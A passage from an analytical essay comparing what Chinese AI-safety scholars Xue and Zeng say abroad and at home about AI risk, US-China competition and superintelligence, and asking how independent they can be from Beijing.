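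He was much less diplomatic about the United States. In Washington he had said the two countries could work together on AI safety. In the interview he said there was "little reason to expect more" from the United States at present, which made China's leadership all the more important. The two statements are compatible, since people often propose cooperation they don't expect to get, but Sanders' audience heard only the first.

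He also described China differently at home. He had told Sanders that its regulation had "weaknesses and problems here and there", but at home he said that no other country was as proactive in guiding AI, and praised Xi's "vision and foresight". He did repeat that governance tends to lag behind technology. He also said that society can't let itself be pushed along by the companies building large models, with no say in where they lead it, which is a fairly bold remark from a director of SenseTime.

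On the AI divide, he added a motive he hadn't mentioned in Washington. He said that building infrastructure and deploying AI in developing countries would give Chinese companies "valuable growth opportunities". The countries could still benefit from the help, but this motive makes it harder to imagine American and Chinese companies doing the work side by side, as he had suggested to Sanders.

The interview fits least well with his claim that there is no AI race between the two countries. In it, he said that perhaps only China and the United States now have the talent and computing power to develop large models. He could answer that two leaders need not be racing, or that a new invention might let others catch up. His Tsinghua speech makes that defense harder, because in it he described a "long-term competition" between whole systems of infrastructure, institutions and public trust, and called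 building such a system a strategic foundation for China's move from follower to "shaper of global technological development". He may think that China and the United States are competing over how well they use AI, and that it's a mistake to see the contest only as a race to build the most powerful model.

Most of that speech was about adoption, a natural subject for a conference on the digital economy. Xue compared today's language models to the engines of early cars, which changed society only after Ford had cut the price and governments had built roads and introduced driving licenses. He was skeptical of people who expect artificial general intelligence within two or three years and assume that economic growth will automatically follow. He said humans should keep the final decision when they work with AI, but he did not discuss AI escaping their control, even though he considered that the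 most worrying risk of all.

Near the end of the *People's Daily* interview, Xue said that a growing number of people in the industry were asking whether it was time to pause. When the interviewer asked whether a pause could work, Xue replied that AI might begin to improve itself without human engineers, and that this stage "must be avoided". He didn't say whether a pause could work, or mention that he had signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Perhaps he has doubts about the statement, or thought the newspaper was the wrong place to go further than the government.

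There is no equally good comparison for Zeng. China Daily, which interviewed him in February, is a state newspaper, but it is published in English and has many foreign readers.

### What they could say, and what nobody asked

Chinese academics have some freedom to disagree about AI risk, but much less freedom to criticize the country's leaders. Singer and colleagues note that university presidents in China are generally Party officials, which keeps research priorities in line with national ones. Xue and Zeng also owe part of their influence to government appointments. It would be naive to treat Xue's praise for Xi in a Party newspaper as a freely given opinion, though there is no way to show that it was insincere.

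A Chinese scholar risks little by warning about loss of control now that Xi has done so. What Xue and Zeng said earlier is better evidence of what they think. Zeng spoke of human extinction at the Security Council in 2023, and Xue co-wrote his article on extreme risks in 2024, while Xi's first known reference to losing control of AI came in 2026. The statement on superintelligence still goes further than government policy. By signing it, they showed that they could take a position the government didn't share, at least on a subject that doesn't threaten the Party.

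Four other subjects would have tested their independence much harder, and the panel never put any of them to the two guests:

- *Censorship.* Xue could have explained how much of the effort that companies spend on "safety" goes into political content.
- *Surveillance.* SenseTime made its name in facial recognition, so Xue was an obvious person to ask about its use by the police.
- *Military AI.* Zeng raised nuclear weapons himself, but nobody asked what China's armed forces do with AI. One member of CnAISDA, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has a branch that offers testing services to the military industry.
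- *Superintelligence in China.* Zeng wants to stop it everywhere, so Sanders could have asked which Chinese companies are trying to build it and whether Zeng has asked them to stop.

They might have refused to answer or given the official reply, but even that would have helped the audience judge how freely they were speaking on everything else. The fourth question was probably the easiest for them to answer honestly, and it was the most relevant to the panel.

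### Sincere experts who are also useful to Beijing

The main reasons to take the two men seriously are their early warnings and what happened afterwards. Xi's words in Shanghai about human control were almost the same as those in their committee's 2021 norms. The committee may not have been his source, because Chinese policy had stressed "controllable" technology for years. But Singer and colleagues already saw signs in 2025 that the group around CnAISDA was influencing the leadership, and official texts have since moved closer to the group's views.

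There is also a good case that they give China a favorable public face. They speak English, hold respected posts and talk about shared dangers, while other officials deal with censorship, chips and the army. Xue's institute reported that the panel showed a "rare alignment" between Chinese and American scholars, a message that helps a government that wants fewer American restrictions. Beijing gets this benefit without accepting a halt or a compulsory safety test.

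Both cases are probably true. A government that wants to look responsible has good reason to promote experts who are sincerely worried, since they are more convincing than diplomats. The experts have reason to accept the posts and the travel, which give them a chance to influence policy. The arrangement would be harder to sustain if they publicly demanded something Beijing had refused, such as a halt that Chinese companies had to obey. Zeng came close to making such a demand on the panel, but he didn't name China or any Chinese company.
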